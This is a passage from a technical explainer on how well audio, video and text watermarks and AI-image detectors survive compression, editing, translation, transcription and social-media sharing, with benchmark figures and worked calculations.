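Other developers try to make the watermark part of the speech. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) describes a pattern that imitates speech and blends into the voiced parts of a recording, so the designers can strengthen it without making it noticeable. *VocBulwark* (2026) builds the mark into the speech generator and reports that more than 98 per cent of bits survive MP3 and Opus at 64 kilobits a second, and about 98 to 99 per cent survive several neural codecs. Each team tested its own design with its own settings, so these scores can't be ranked against AudioSeal's.

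Most voice messages and internet calls still use conventional codecs such as Opus, which AudioSeal and WavMark survived easily at 32 kilobits a second. Neural codecs are more common in AI audio tools, so someone who uses such a tool to clean up or restyle a voice recording may accidentally remove its watermark, just as an AI photo editor can remove one from a picture.

### Noise, rooms and live calls

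The effect of background noise depends on the watermark and on the type and level of noise, so a claim that a watermark survives noise means little without those details. In the October benchmark, the noise had a thousandth of the power of the sound, and AudioSeal's base model recovered nearly every payload. Brulec and colleagues used white noise with a hundredth of the power of the speech, which a listener would notice but could easily talk over. AudioSeal's detection fell to 52 per cent and WavMark's to 6.6 per cent. Juvela's result of 99.9 per cent for AudioSeal came from recorded everyday noise, which has most of its energy in particular frequencies and leaves gaps elsewhere.

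Watermarks are even less likely to survive when a recording is played through a loudspeaker and captured with a microphone. The loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds echoes, and the microphone picks up background noise. In *SoK*, a comparison of nine audio watermarks, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) played marked recordings on a laptop and re-recorded them from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. Before re-recording, the decoders read nearly all the bits. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre were clearly readable, and the other seven were close to chance. At the longer distances, most decoders read less than 60 per cent of the bits correctly.

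The team used five recordings for each watermark, which gives 80 bits for a 16-bit payload. Random guesses would get between 39 and 61 per cent of those bits right about 95 times in 100, so a score of 40 or 60 per cent is compatible with a watermark that has vanished. The drop from nearly perfect to about half is large enough to be convincing, but five recordings are too few to rank the watermarks that failed or to show how distance affects the two that did best.

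Changing the loudspeaker or microphone made little difference to the scores. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, most watermarks already scored near chance with the standard equipment, so a different device could not make the results much worse.

AudioSeal did much better under Juvela's simulated echo, remaining detectable in 81.7 per cent of recordings. But simulated echo leaves out the loudspeaker, the microphone and the other sounds in the room. Juvela's test also measured detection, while the other test measured whether the watermark's bits could be read, which is harder.

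Besides limiting the frequency band, a live phone call may introduce echo, lost packets and uneven delays. *CallShield* (2026) describes a 16-bit watermark for authenticating callers. The watermark kept high bit accuracy under simulated faults of this kind, even at its lowest strength. Stronger settings brought little benefit and made the speech sound less natural.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks the speech of real people rather than AI output. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, picks up its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw, and uses them to create a watermark in the outgoing voice. The ultrasound doesn't have to survive the call, because the information derived from it is in audible speech sampled 16,000 times a second. The researchers trained the system with codec compression, echo and reverberation, and report that it withstands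 telephone distortions. However, both people on the call need the app, and a missing watermark doesn't show that the caller is an AI, since most human callers don't have one either.

### Speed, pitch and new voices

People often speed up songs and voice clips before they post them. Playing a clip 5 per cent faster without correcting the pitch moves a tone at 2,000 hertz to 2,100 hertz and shortens a one-second block to about 0.95 seconds. A decoder that searches for the watermark at the original frequencies and times is then misaligned, as an image decoder is after a crop.

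In the harsher experiment by Kazempourradi and colleagues, AudioSeal did not survive any of the changes in speed, tempo or pitch. Wen and colleagues found that pitch shifts reduced bit accuracy below 60 per cent for all nine watermarks they tested, while the sound quality remained high. *NeuMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for neural codecs, reports that speed changes remained difficult for every method tested.

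Stretching a recording without changing its pitch is less destructive for some designs. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Timbre, WavMark and an older method called Patchwork stayed above 80 per cent accuracy, while most of the others fell to chance. Wen and colleagues credit the three methods' resilience to repeating the pattern throughout the recording.

Wen and colleagues found that voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another, brought all seven watermarks they tested down to about 50 per cent. The software regenerates the speech in the new voice and is not designed to reproduce the watermark. The team studied voice conversion as a way to remove watermarks on purpose, but a voice-changing filter that works the same way would also remove them.

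### How video compression weakens a pattern

A video encoder stores only some frames as complete pictures. It predicts the others from neighbouring frames by finding similar blocks and recording how far each has moved, then rounds the remaining difference.

Suppose a watermark puts the same faint pattern in the same place in every frame. If the camera and the scene are still, the encoder can copy each block with its part of the pattern, and the watermark survives as well as it did in the complete picture. If a car drives across the scene, the encoder copies the car from its old position, along with the part of the pattern that was there. The correct pattern for the new position differs by only one or two grey levels, and if the encoder rounds this difference to zero, the frame shows the car with a displaced piece of watermark.

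Quality settings determine how much detail the encoder rounds away. H.264, the most common video format, often uses a scale called CRF, on which higher numbers mean smaller files and lower quality. Raising CRF by six points roughly doubles the size of the rounding steps, so a watermark that survives at CRF 22 may largely disappear at CRF 28.

The decoder can make up for much of this loss by combining frames. The network gives each bit a positive or negative score in each frame, and the Video Seal and PixelSeal decoders average these scores over the whole clip before deciding between one and zero. If the watermark's contribution to a score were half as large as the typical random error, the decoder would misread 31 per cent of the bits from a single frame. Averaging 25 frames partly cancels the errors, making them five times smaller, so the decoder would misread only 0.6 per cent.

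This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. In compressed video, errors are correlated because the encoder copies damaged blocks from one frame to the next, so the real gain is smaller. A very short clip also gives the decoder fewer frames to average.

The result depends on how the frames are combined. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares four video watermarks, with seven ways of combining detections, on clips from three AI video generators. Most other tests, including the October benchmark, use mainly camera footage.

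### Six clips and a watermark that was too strong

Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked six 2.5-second high-definition clips, with scenes including a running crowd, trees and a kayak. They required a watermark to keep at least 95 per cent of its bits in every clip after H.264 compression at CRF 23, a common default.

| Watermark and strength | VMAF | Bits read correctly, all clips | Bits read correctly, worst clip | Clips with every bit correct |
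|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, 0.2 (default) | 95.5 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 4 of 6 |
| PixelSeal, 0.4 | 86.0 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 5 of 6 |
| Video Seal, 0.2 (default) | 94.0 | 98.6% | 92.2% | 4 of 6 |
| Video Seal, 0.4 | 82.1 | 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Video Seal, 0.7 | 66.6 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Video Seal, 1.1 | 54.6 | 95.4% | 90.2% | 0 of 6 |

At default strength, PixelSeal missed the requirement on one clip, the crowd scene, and Video Seal missed it on another, the trees. Doubling the strength fixed both failures but clearly reduced picture quality.

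A checker may still detect a watermark that misses the 95 per cent requirement. Video Seal's worst result at the default strength was about 236 correct bits out of 256, and a checker that knows the payload needs only 167, which every clip in the table reached.

Video Seal did worse at strength 1.1 than at 0.4 after all eight kinds of compression and resizing or cropping in the test. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest this is because the codec damages even very strong patterns and the detector was not trained on patterns of that strength. A developer who strengthens a fragile watermark may therefore end up with both a worse picture and a less readable mark.

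A test on six clips can show that a watermark sometimes fails, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. If the watermark succeeds on all six, its true success rate could still be as low as 54 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If two equally good watermarks were compared, one would beat the other on all six clips about once in 32 tries. The paper therefore describes the video results without claiming that the differences are statistically significant. The fall in robustness at strength 1.1 is more credible than a small difference in averages because it appeared after every transformation, but those transformations all used the same six clips.

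### Frame rates, excerpts and screen recordings

In a second, broader experiment, the same team tested 120 five-second clips marked with Video Seal. They altered each clip in 24 ways, including stronger compression, a reduction to 15 frames a second, playback at 1.25 times the speed, a 2.5-second excerpt and a simulated screen recording. They could still confirm the expected payload in 92 per cent of the 3,000 files, which included the unaltered clips.

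The main failure was picture-in-picture, where the marked clip appeared at half size on top of another video. If that defeated the watermark in all 120 clips, it would account for about half of the roughly 240 failures. The remaining 120 or so would be spread over 23 other kinds of change and the unaltered files, so at most about one other change could have defeated the watermark in every clip. The watermark also failed in some simulated screen recordings.

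Changing the frame rate threatens this kind of watermark much less than changing the speed threatens an audio watermark. Each video frame carries the whole message, so dropping every second frame leaves the decoder with fewer readings but doesn't disturb the pattern in the remaining frames. The same is true of cutting a clip short, as long as enough frames are left to average.

Video Seal also passed the test after 50 per cent crops, but in the team's experiments on still pictures, a crop that kept half of each side had reduced detection of the same family of watermark to chance. Averaging can strengthen a weak signal but can't create one, so other differences between the two experiments, such as picture size, probably matter. Until somebody isolates the cause, it would be risky to promise that video watermarks survive heavy crops. Many of the 120 clips also came from four animated or effects-heavy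 films, which limits their variety.

A simulated screen recording is an easier test for a watermark than filming a television with a phone, which adds perspective distortion, reflections and a mismatch between the screen's refresh rate and the camera's frame rate. The phone also records the soundtrack through the air from the television's loudspeakers. If the generator marked the sound and the picture separately, the loudspeaker tests suggest that the sound mark would often be lost, even where the picture mark remained readable.

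The checker's computer can also introduce small errors. Video files store brightness and colour separately, and most detectors need them converted into red, green and blue. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same 12 compressed videos on two types of processor. The decoded frames were identical before conversion, but the same conversion software produced slightly different colours on each machine. This changed one or two of the 256 payload bits in two of the videos. When both machines received the same converted colours, their detectors agreed almost exactly. An error this small can make an exact search for an identifier succeed on one computer and fail on another.

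None of these experiments involved sending a video through several real platforms in a row, which is how many popular clips travel. Each platform may change the frame size, the quality setting and which frames are stored as complete pictures, so each round of compression can damage a different part of the watermark. In the September 2026 upload test, SynthID marks were still detectable in downloaded posts, but those files had been through only one platform. Multiplying the results of a single H.264 pass can't predict the outcome of five, because the losses in successive passes are not independent.

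## Text watermarks under copying, translation and transcription

Text watermarks for AI output use the choice of words. They can't rely on thousands of tiny changes, as image and audio watermarks do with pixels or sound samples, because changing even one letter produces a misspelling. At many points in a sentence, several next words would do about equally well, and a language model normally picks among them at random. A watermarking system replaces this randomness with a rule based on a secret key, and anyone who has the key can later check whether a text follows the rule. The pattern survives anything that preserves the words and their order, such as copying or careful retyping, but translation destroys it.

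### The green list

The design that is easiest to understand dates from 2023. Before the model writes each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word or words and uses the result to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes every green word slightly more likely. Because the split depends on the preceding words, no word is green everywhere, and readers don't notice the model favouring particular words. Models actually write tokens, but this section uses whole words to keep the examples simple.

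Suppose a model has written "The meeting was long and" and gives "tiring" a probability of 50 per cent, "dull" 30 per cent and "tedious" 20 per cent. If "dull" and "tedious" are green, the software might raise their combined probability from 50 to 70 per cent. After "The capital of France is", the same adjustment barely changes the probabilities, because "Paris" already has nearly all of it.

The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. It rebuilds the split at each word from the key and the preceding words, then counts the green words. Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Notes*, gives the score:

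z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

G is the number of green words, T is the length of the text and g is the share of green words expected in unmarked text. The top line is the surplus of green words, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance surplus. In a text of 200 words with 75 per cent green and 50 per cent expected, G is 150:

z = (150 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50 / 7.07 = 7.1

If the tests are independent, about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts exceeds a threshold of 4 by chance. Repeated phrases make the tests less independent, because the same word after the same preceding words always gives the same result. To limit this problem, a detector can count each repeated sequence only once.

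The score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 75 per cent of the words are green, 64 words are enough to reach a score of 4. If 60 per cent are green, which is more realistic for text with few free word choices, it takes 400 words.

*Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the Oxford research group blog BLOPIG, points out that this design changes the model's probabilities by favouring green words, so favouring them strongly makes the writing worse.

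### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids that drawback by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces the principle to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

SynthID-Text picks each word through a small tournament. In the long meeting example, a two-round tournament starts with four candidates drawn according to the model's probabilities, say "tiring", "dull", "tiring" and "tedious". The key and the preceding words give each candidate word a secret 0 or 1 for each round. In each match, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. If "tiring" has a 0 in the first round and the other two words have a 1, "dull" and "tedious" each beat a "tiring". If "dull" then has a 0 in the second round and "tedious" a 1, the model writes "tedious".

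Each word's bit is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so over many contexts "tiring" still wins about half the time. But the winning words have more 1s than chance would give. When two different words meet, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only if both do. When a word meets itself, the chance of a 1 stays at one in two. With these three candidates, two random draws produce the same word 38 per cent of the time, so the winner's average first-round bit is 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.66. When the model gives one word a probability of 98 per cent, the average is only 0.51. The detector recomputes the bits for every word in a text and checks whether their average is too far above 0.5 to be likely by chance.

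Software can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities directly. In Google's developer documentation, this step comes after top-k and top-p, two settings that shorten the list of candidate words. If a developer shortens the list to a single word, the tournament has only one candidate, so the text has no watermark.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

The use of text watermarks spread quickly in the second half of 2026, largely because of the EU marking duty. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* dates Google's marking of Gemini text to 2024. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain.

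| Company | Text that carries the mark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini text | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | Text from 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, with a gradual start from October; text from some models for developers who switch marking on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

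Reports from August on which Claude models have the watermark are out of date. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described a policy for models launched after 2 August. By early December, Anthropic's list ranged from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. It also covered text that customers get through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes top-k, top-p or the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. Text that an older model wrote before Anthropic added the watermark remains unmarked.

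OpenAI could have watermarked text years ago. Scott Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that a colleague at OpenAI built and tested his watermarking scheme, but the leadership feared that customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* also quotes the company's concern that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

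According to Information Age, Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the EU's new rules. Google offers reference code that lets others add its watermark to open models, but anyone who runs such a model can leave the watermark out.

Public access to the detectors is the weakest part of the arrangement. In August, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to check for Claude's watermark, but in November Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) reported that most people still couldn't. Anthropic's detector preview is open to applicants such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that must check their own output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and the company has kept its detector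 off the public web.

Each company also has its own key, so a detector for Claude's mark can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Someone checking a paragraph of unknown origin would need access to several detectors. Because access is restricted, outsiders can't easily repeat the companies' robustness tests.

### Copying and reformatting

Copied text keeps its word-choice watermark, and the detector can also test an excerpt. If the test for each word uses the four words before it, cutting off the beginning of a text only prevents the detector from testing the excerpt's first four words.

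Other ways of marking text depend on features that ordinary handling discards. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes an old method for printed documents that recorded bits by shifting lines slightly up or down, but reformatting removed the mark. Hidden characters, such as those in C2PA's text manifests, can survive pasting but don't appear on paper or on screen. Anthropic and OpenAI say their watermarks add no hidden characters.

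The table follows from where each signal is stored:

| What happens to the text | Record in the file | Hidden characters | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | Disappears | Survive unless an app deletes them | Survives |
| New font or page width | May no longer match the file | Usually survive | Survives |
| Retyping | Disappears | Disappear | Survives, apart from typing errors |
| Screenshot and text recognition | Disappears | Disappear | Survives, apart from misread words |
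| Reading aloud and transcription | Disappears | Disappear | Survives, apart from misheard words |
| Translation | Disappears | Usually disappear | Disappears |

Reformatting can weaken a watermark even when every word stays the same, because punctuation and formatting symbols can be tokens too. Chatbots often put asterisks around bold words, and the app turns them into bold type. If the detector receives the text without the asterisks, the words just after each missing symbol no longer follow the same tokens as when the text was generated, so the tests on those words give random results.

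In a known extreme case of this, a user asks the model to put an emoji between all the words, then deletes the emojis. The remaining words are all the model's own and in the right order, but none is preceded by the same text as when the model chose it. Losing a few asterisks from a long answer does far less damage to the watermark.

Anthropic says computer code generally carries less of the watermark than prose, because much of it has to be exact. Aaronson is more optimistic, since programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of a sum. But many programmers run automatic formatters that standardise spacing, which UNU notes can scramble the signal.

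### What a few wrong words cost

A wrong word affects the tests for later words as well as its own. If each test depends on a word and the four before it, replacing one word randomizes the test for that word and the tests for the next four. Inserting or deleting a word also disrupts the tests that follow it.

If errors affect 5 per cent of words at random, the chance that all five words in a test are correct is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. Tests with a wrong word come out green half the time, as in unmarked text, so the surplus of 50 green words in the 200-word example shrinks to about 39 and z falls from 7.1 to 5.5. If errors affect 20 per cent of words, all five words are correct in only 33 per cent of tests and z falls to 2.3.

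| Share of words wrong | z if a test uses five words | z if a test uses two words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 3.5 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent substitutions, that the text keeps its length and that a damaged test is equally likely to pass or fail. They are also averages, and individual scores vary by about one point in either direction. When the average is 4.2, roughly four texts in ten would fall below a threshold of 4. Lowering the threshold to 2.3 would catch more texts, including about half of those with 20 per cent errors, but would allow about 1 per cent false positives.

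Tests that use fewer words withstand errors better. But shorter sequences recur more often, which makes the secret preferences tied to them easier for an outsider to learn. Anthropic says only that its method uses "a few words that come before", so the five-word column may not predict results for Claude.

Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. Rewriting one continuous passage of 40 words changes 20 per cent of the text but damages only 44 tests, 40 in the passage and four after it. The average z is 5.5, compared with 2.3 when the same number of changes are scattered. Replacing the introduction may therefore harm the watermark less than changing a word in every line.

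### Length, subject and editing

The most useful measurements of a deployed text watermark come from OpenAI's own tests, which Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95 per cent of those with 400.

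At 200 tokens, where the EU Code's exemption for short text ends, OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited psychology passages. If every passage carried an equally strong signal, doubling the length to 400 tokens should have raised detection from 80 to about 98 per cent. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that some passages leave the model far less freedom in choosing words than others.

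Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where substituting a different word often introduces an error. A May study for the European Commission (2026) treats consistency across subjects and purposes as part of a technique's reliability, and resilience to editing as part of its robustness. A watermark can do well on one and badly on the other, so a detection rate measured on essays is a poor guide to the rate for a worksheet of equations.

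OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17 per cent after 25 per cent of the words had changed. This drop is consistent with a detector that tests overlapping sequences of words, since random changes on that scale leave only 42 per cent of three-word sequences and 24 per cent of five-word sequences intact.

Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, while replacing every word will. Both companies can be right if "light" means a few words in a hundred. But neither of Anthropic's two public explanations gives a detection rate for any kind of text, so they don't establish where light editing ends. OpenAI's earlier assessment of its own watermark, quoted by BetaNews, called it effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". The newer figure should carry more weight because it states how much of the text changed.

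Mixing marked text with human writing dilutes the signal without damaging it. Suppose a student puts the 200 marked words into an essay of 1,000 words and writes the rest. The surplus is still 50 green words, but the chance variation is now larger:

z = 50 / √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2

The whole essay scores below the threshold of 4, although the marked passage alone would score 7.1. A checker could test each paragraph separately, but each extra test adds a chance of a false positive, so the threshold would have to rise.

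Axios warned that companies could add an AI watermark to human-written press releases just by having Claude tidy them up. Judging by Anthropic's fuller explanation, this is less likely with simple proofreading. When the model only has to repeat a sentence and fix a comma, almost every next word is already determined, so the watermark can attach only to the few corrections. The more the model rewrites, the more likely the press release is to test positive.

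A summary made of whole sentences from the original can keep the mark if it is long enough. At 75 per cent green, 100 copied words would have an average z-score of 5, and 50 words only 3.5. A summary in new words loses the original mark, except in any long quotations. If Claude writes that summary, it carries Claude's mark, whoever wrote the original.

### Paraphrase and translation

A full paraphrase by another model replaces many words and reorders others, so few of the original word sequences remain. Aaronson considers this the main technical weakness of his own scheme and of Claude's. He lists translation and paraphrasing with an open model among the easy ways to remove the mark. He is describing deliberate removal, but the same thing happens when someone asks an app to make a paragraph friendlier.

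Translation removes the watermark. The key assigns secret bits to each word based on the words before it, and the bits for a French sentence are unrelated to those for the English one, so the translated text scores like any unmarked text. This can happen unintentionally, since a browser may translate a web page automatically and a reader may then copy the result into a message.

Translating the text back into English restores the meaning but only some of the wording. If a random 60 per cent of the words returned to their original places, only 8 per cent of five-word sequences would be intact, and the 200-word example would score about 0.5.

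The translating program can also add its own watermark. Anthropic says translations by Claude carry its watermark because Claude chooses every word. A German article by a human journalist can therefore test positive for Claude after Claude translates it into English. If ChatGPT wrote the German article, Claude's translation would replace OpenAI's watermark with Anthropic's, and a checker would detect Claude but not ChatGPT.

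Researchers are trying to put the signal in the meaning of a text, which a good paraphrase or translation preserves. Aaronson says this semantic watermarking "seems to work", though without theoretical guarantees. He also cites a result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be foolproof.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) shows how hard such a design is to test fairly. The researchers had the small model Llama-3.2-3B continue web texts by 200 tokens. They then had the more capable GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the marked continuations or translate them into German or French. In each of three runs, they tested 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts, with thresholds set on unmarked English.

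Only the marked texts were paraphrased and translated, so the test couldn't show whether unmarked German text scores higher than unmarked English text. The paper therefore warns against assuming that its detection rates for altered texts correspond to a false-positive rate of 1 or 5 per cent.

### Screenshots and text recognition

A screenshot of an AI answer contains the watermarked words, but as a picture. A platform that checks the picture for image watermarks or metadata won't find the text watermark. To find it, someone has to extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR) and run the right text detector on them.

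A small character error rate produces a larger word error rate. If OCR misreads 1 per cent of characters at random, about 5 per cent of five-letter words will be wrong, which would lower z in the 200-word example from 7.1 to 5.5. If it misreads 4.4 per cent of characters, 20 per cent of the words will be wrong and z would drop to 2.3. These figures are calculated from the simple five-word model, not measured on Claude's or Google's watermark. In real images errors often cluster, for example where a photographed page curves away from the camera, and clustered errors do less damage than the same number spread at random.

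OCR can also weaken the signal by reading every word correctly but in the wrong order. If a page has two columns with eight words to a line, and the software reads straight across both, the first four words of each line follow the wrong words. Half the five-word tests then fail, and z falls to 3.5. Buttons, usernames and captions mixed into the text cause smaller breaks of the same kind.

Many screenshots show too little text to pass. One that shows 60 words of the example text would average 3.9 even with perfect text recognition. A long answer spread over several screenshots could pass if someone joined the pieces in order and removed any overlap.

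### Speech and transcripts

Converting speech to text destroys any audio watermark, however robust, because the watermark is in the sound wave and the transcript contains only the words. A journalist who receives the transcript of an AI-generated voice message can't recover the watermark from it.

A watermark in the choice of words can survive being read aloud and transcribed. If a human newsreader reads out a script by Claude, a transcript could in principle carry Claude's watermark, because the pattern is in the sentences. If an AI voice reads a text by a human author, the recording may have an audio watermark, but the transcript has no watermark.

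Chu, Chen and Lu (2026) tested this route in *SSTMark*. They transcribed AI-generated speech and replaced some words with synonyms to embed a watermark. The speech generator CosyVoice then read the new text aloud, in recordings averaging about 40 seconds. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribed the recordings. A detector found the watermark in 91.0 per cent of the transcripts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and in 84.7 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

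The mark also withstood damage to the sound, because the recogniser could still transcribe the words. Detection at the 1 per cent setting was 88.3 per cent with white noise as strong as the speech, 91.4 per cent after Opus compression at 16 kilobits a second, and 91.0 per cent at one and a half times normal speed. It was 90.2 per cent after compression with the neural codec EnCodec, which badly damages some audio watermarks.

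The comparison with audio watermarks in the same experiment needs more caution. Chu and colleagues detected AudioSeal in none of their recordings after Opus compression at 48 kilobits a second, whereas Juvela's team detected it in every recording at 32. A lower bitrate should make detection harder, so the discrepancy probably comes from how the two teams processed the files. This doesn't affect the results for the word-based mark.

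The choice of software made a modest difference. Switching the speech generator to F5-TTS lowered detection on undamaged recordings from 91.0 to 85.9 per cent. Replacing Whisper with a different recogniser lowered the average across the signal-processing tests from 90.2 to 84.7 per cent.

The SSTMark results are good evidence that a word-choice watermark can survive speech, but they don't directly test the marks in Claude or Gemini. Each test in SSTMark depends on only two words, the current one and the one before it. If a recogniser got 5 per cent of words wrong at random, 90 per cent of those tests would be intact, compared with 77 per cent for tests that use five words. SSTMark also rewrites finished text quite freely, and its rewritten texts scored 0.59 on BLEU-4, a scale where 1 means the same wording as the original. SynthID-Text doesn't replace words in finished text, so its signal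 may be weaker in the same number of words.

The 91.0 per cent figure also doesn't show how much the speech step alone reduced detection, because it covers both the reading and the transcription. Chu and colleagues suspect that many of the misses came from texts too short to contain enough marked words.

Everyday recordings add other errors. People skip words, improvise and interrupt one another. A transcriber has to guess the punctuation and may write "20" where the script had "twenty". If the detector's tests include punctuation, each wrong comma can disrupt several of them. Many voice messages are also shorter than the 40-second recordings in the experiment, and Chu and colleagues say they still have to improve performance on short speech.

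## Detectors that rely on traces of generation

Artefact detectors can check pictures, recordings and videos that nobody marked, but they rely on accidental traces that nobody designed to last. Many of these traces are in a picture's finest detail, which ordinary uploads remove. A detector that is almost perfect in the laboratory can therefore miss nearly every AI image after a few rounds of sharing.

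### What the detectors look for

Most image generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps, a process called upsampling. The simplest way to enlarge a row is to write every value twice, which turns 100, 105, 109 into 100, 100, 105, 105, 109, 109. Later layers of the network adjust the values, perhaps to 100, 101, 105, 106, 109, 110. The differences between neighbours are then 1, 4, 1, 3 and 1, which alternate between small and large. The detector NPR, short for neighbouring pixel relationships, measures local differences of this kind. Other detectors look for the same regularity in the picture's frequency spectrum, where it appears as peaks.

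Some detectors use the statistics of noise and texture instead. Camera sensors add random noise, and generators imitate it imperfectly, so very fine patterns in a generated image can be weaker or stronger than in a photograph.

Reconstruction detectors pass a picture through an autoencoder and compare the result with the original. A picture that came out of an autoencoder barely changes on a second trip through it, while a photograph changes more. *Déjà VAE*, a study from November 2026, measures the change like this:

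movement = 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(R(x)))

Here x is the picture, R(x) is the autoencoder's copy of it, and φ is the list of numbers an image-recognition network uses to describe a picture. The cosine is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction, so a value close to 1 means the description barely changed, which suggests an AI image.

This trace is specific to one exact autoencoder. For four versions of Stable Diffusion, testing with the generator's own autoencoder detected 94 to 100 per cent of the images at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, while testing with near-identical versions of it detected only 7 to 42 per cent. Someone who doesn't know which generator made a picture may easily test it with the wrong autoencoder.

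Detectors can also look for errors in what an image shows, such as shadows that point in different directions or impossible perspective. These errors survive compression as long as they remain visible, but they become rarer as generators improve. Garbled lettering used to be a sign that a picture was AI-generated, as Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *TextRich* (2026), but current models write legible text.

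### Why a watermark has the advantage

NPR measures an alternation that repeats every two pixels, and JPEG compression mostly removes patterns this fine. Shrinking the picture to three-quarters of its size also damages the alternation, because each pair of pixels is squeezed into the space of one and a half.

The designer of a watermark can plan for such losses, but the developer of an artefact detector controls only the detector. If compression has completely erased a trace, further training cannot recover it. Accidental traces also have no equivalent of the expected-payload formula, so developers have to measure the false-positive rate by testing the detector on real photographs.

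*Déjà VAE* compared its own reconstruction detector with SimLBR, a detector that reads broader features of a picture. The reconstruction detector found 97.4 per cent of untouched images from three generators, and 94.7 per cent after they were shrunk to three-quarters size. It found 78.4 per cent when the shrunken images were also saved as JPEGs at quality 75, and 72.9 per cent when images were enlarged by half. SimLBR found 90.0 per cent of untouched images and stayed between 87 and 92 per cent throughout. The study set a new threshold for each kind of processing, which favours both detectors.

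### RRDataset before and after sharing

RRDataset, the collection of shared and rephotographed images from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, contains 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures of wars, disasters, politics and daily life. Each picture was shared two to six times, and three-quarters were shared three to five times, across a total of eight services. The re-digitised copies include scans and photographs of colour prints, and photographs of screens and projections. The researchers tested 17 detectors and ten general-purpose models that can interpret pictures. The table gives a selection.

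| Detector | AI images found: original | After sharing | After re-digitising | Real images accepted: original | After sharing | After re-digitising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 83% |
| GramNet | 81% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 76% | 62% |
| NPR | 49% | 28% | 39% | 96% | 97% | 92% |
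| Freq-Net | 76% | 4% | 37% | 82% | 99% | 78% |
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% | 93% | 90% | 77% |

SAFE had the best detection rate on the originals and the worst on the shared copies. After sharing, it classified almost every image as real, including 99 per cent of the genuine photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate for generated images and its acceptance rate for genuine ones, was 50 per cent, no better than chance.

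A detector that still works after an image is uploaded may fail after the image is rephotographed. DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reproduce a picture, was unaffected by sharing but found only 1 in 100 AI images after re-digitising. AIDE, which combines noise patterns with the content of the scene, changed little in either test, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of real photographs even before images were shared or re-digitised. Freq-Net's apparent recovery after re-digitising, from 4 to 37 per cent, is mostly not a real improvement, because it also flagged 22 per cent of the real images. It seems to react to fine patterns that rephotographing adds.

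The 192 people in a parallel test also had trouble. Those who judged everyday scenes recognised 65 per cent of the original AI images but only 47 per cent of the shared ones. After seeing a few examples, they recognised 66 per cent of the shared ones.

The researchers had first fine-tuned nearly all of the detectors on part of RRDataset, an advantage the detectors wouldn't have in practice. DRCT's overall accuracy was 90 per cent. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DRCT on RRDataset for *WildAIGC-Bench*, they got 60 per cent. Fine-tuning is the most likely reason for the gap, although the teams may also have used different versions of the detector or different selections of images.

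### Pictures from real feeds

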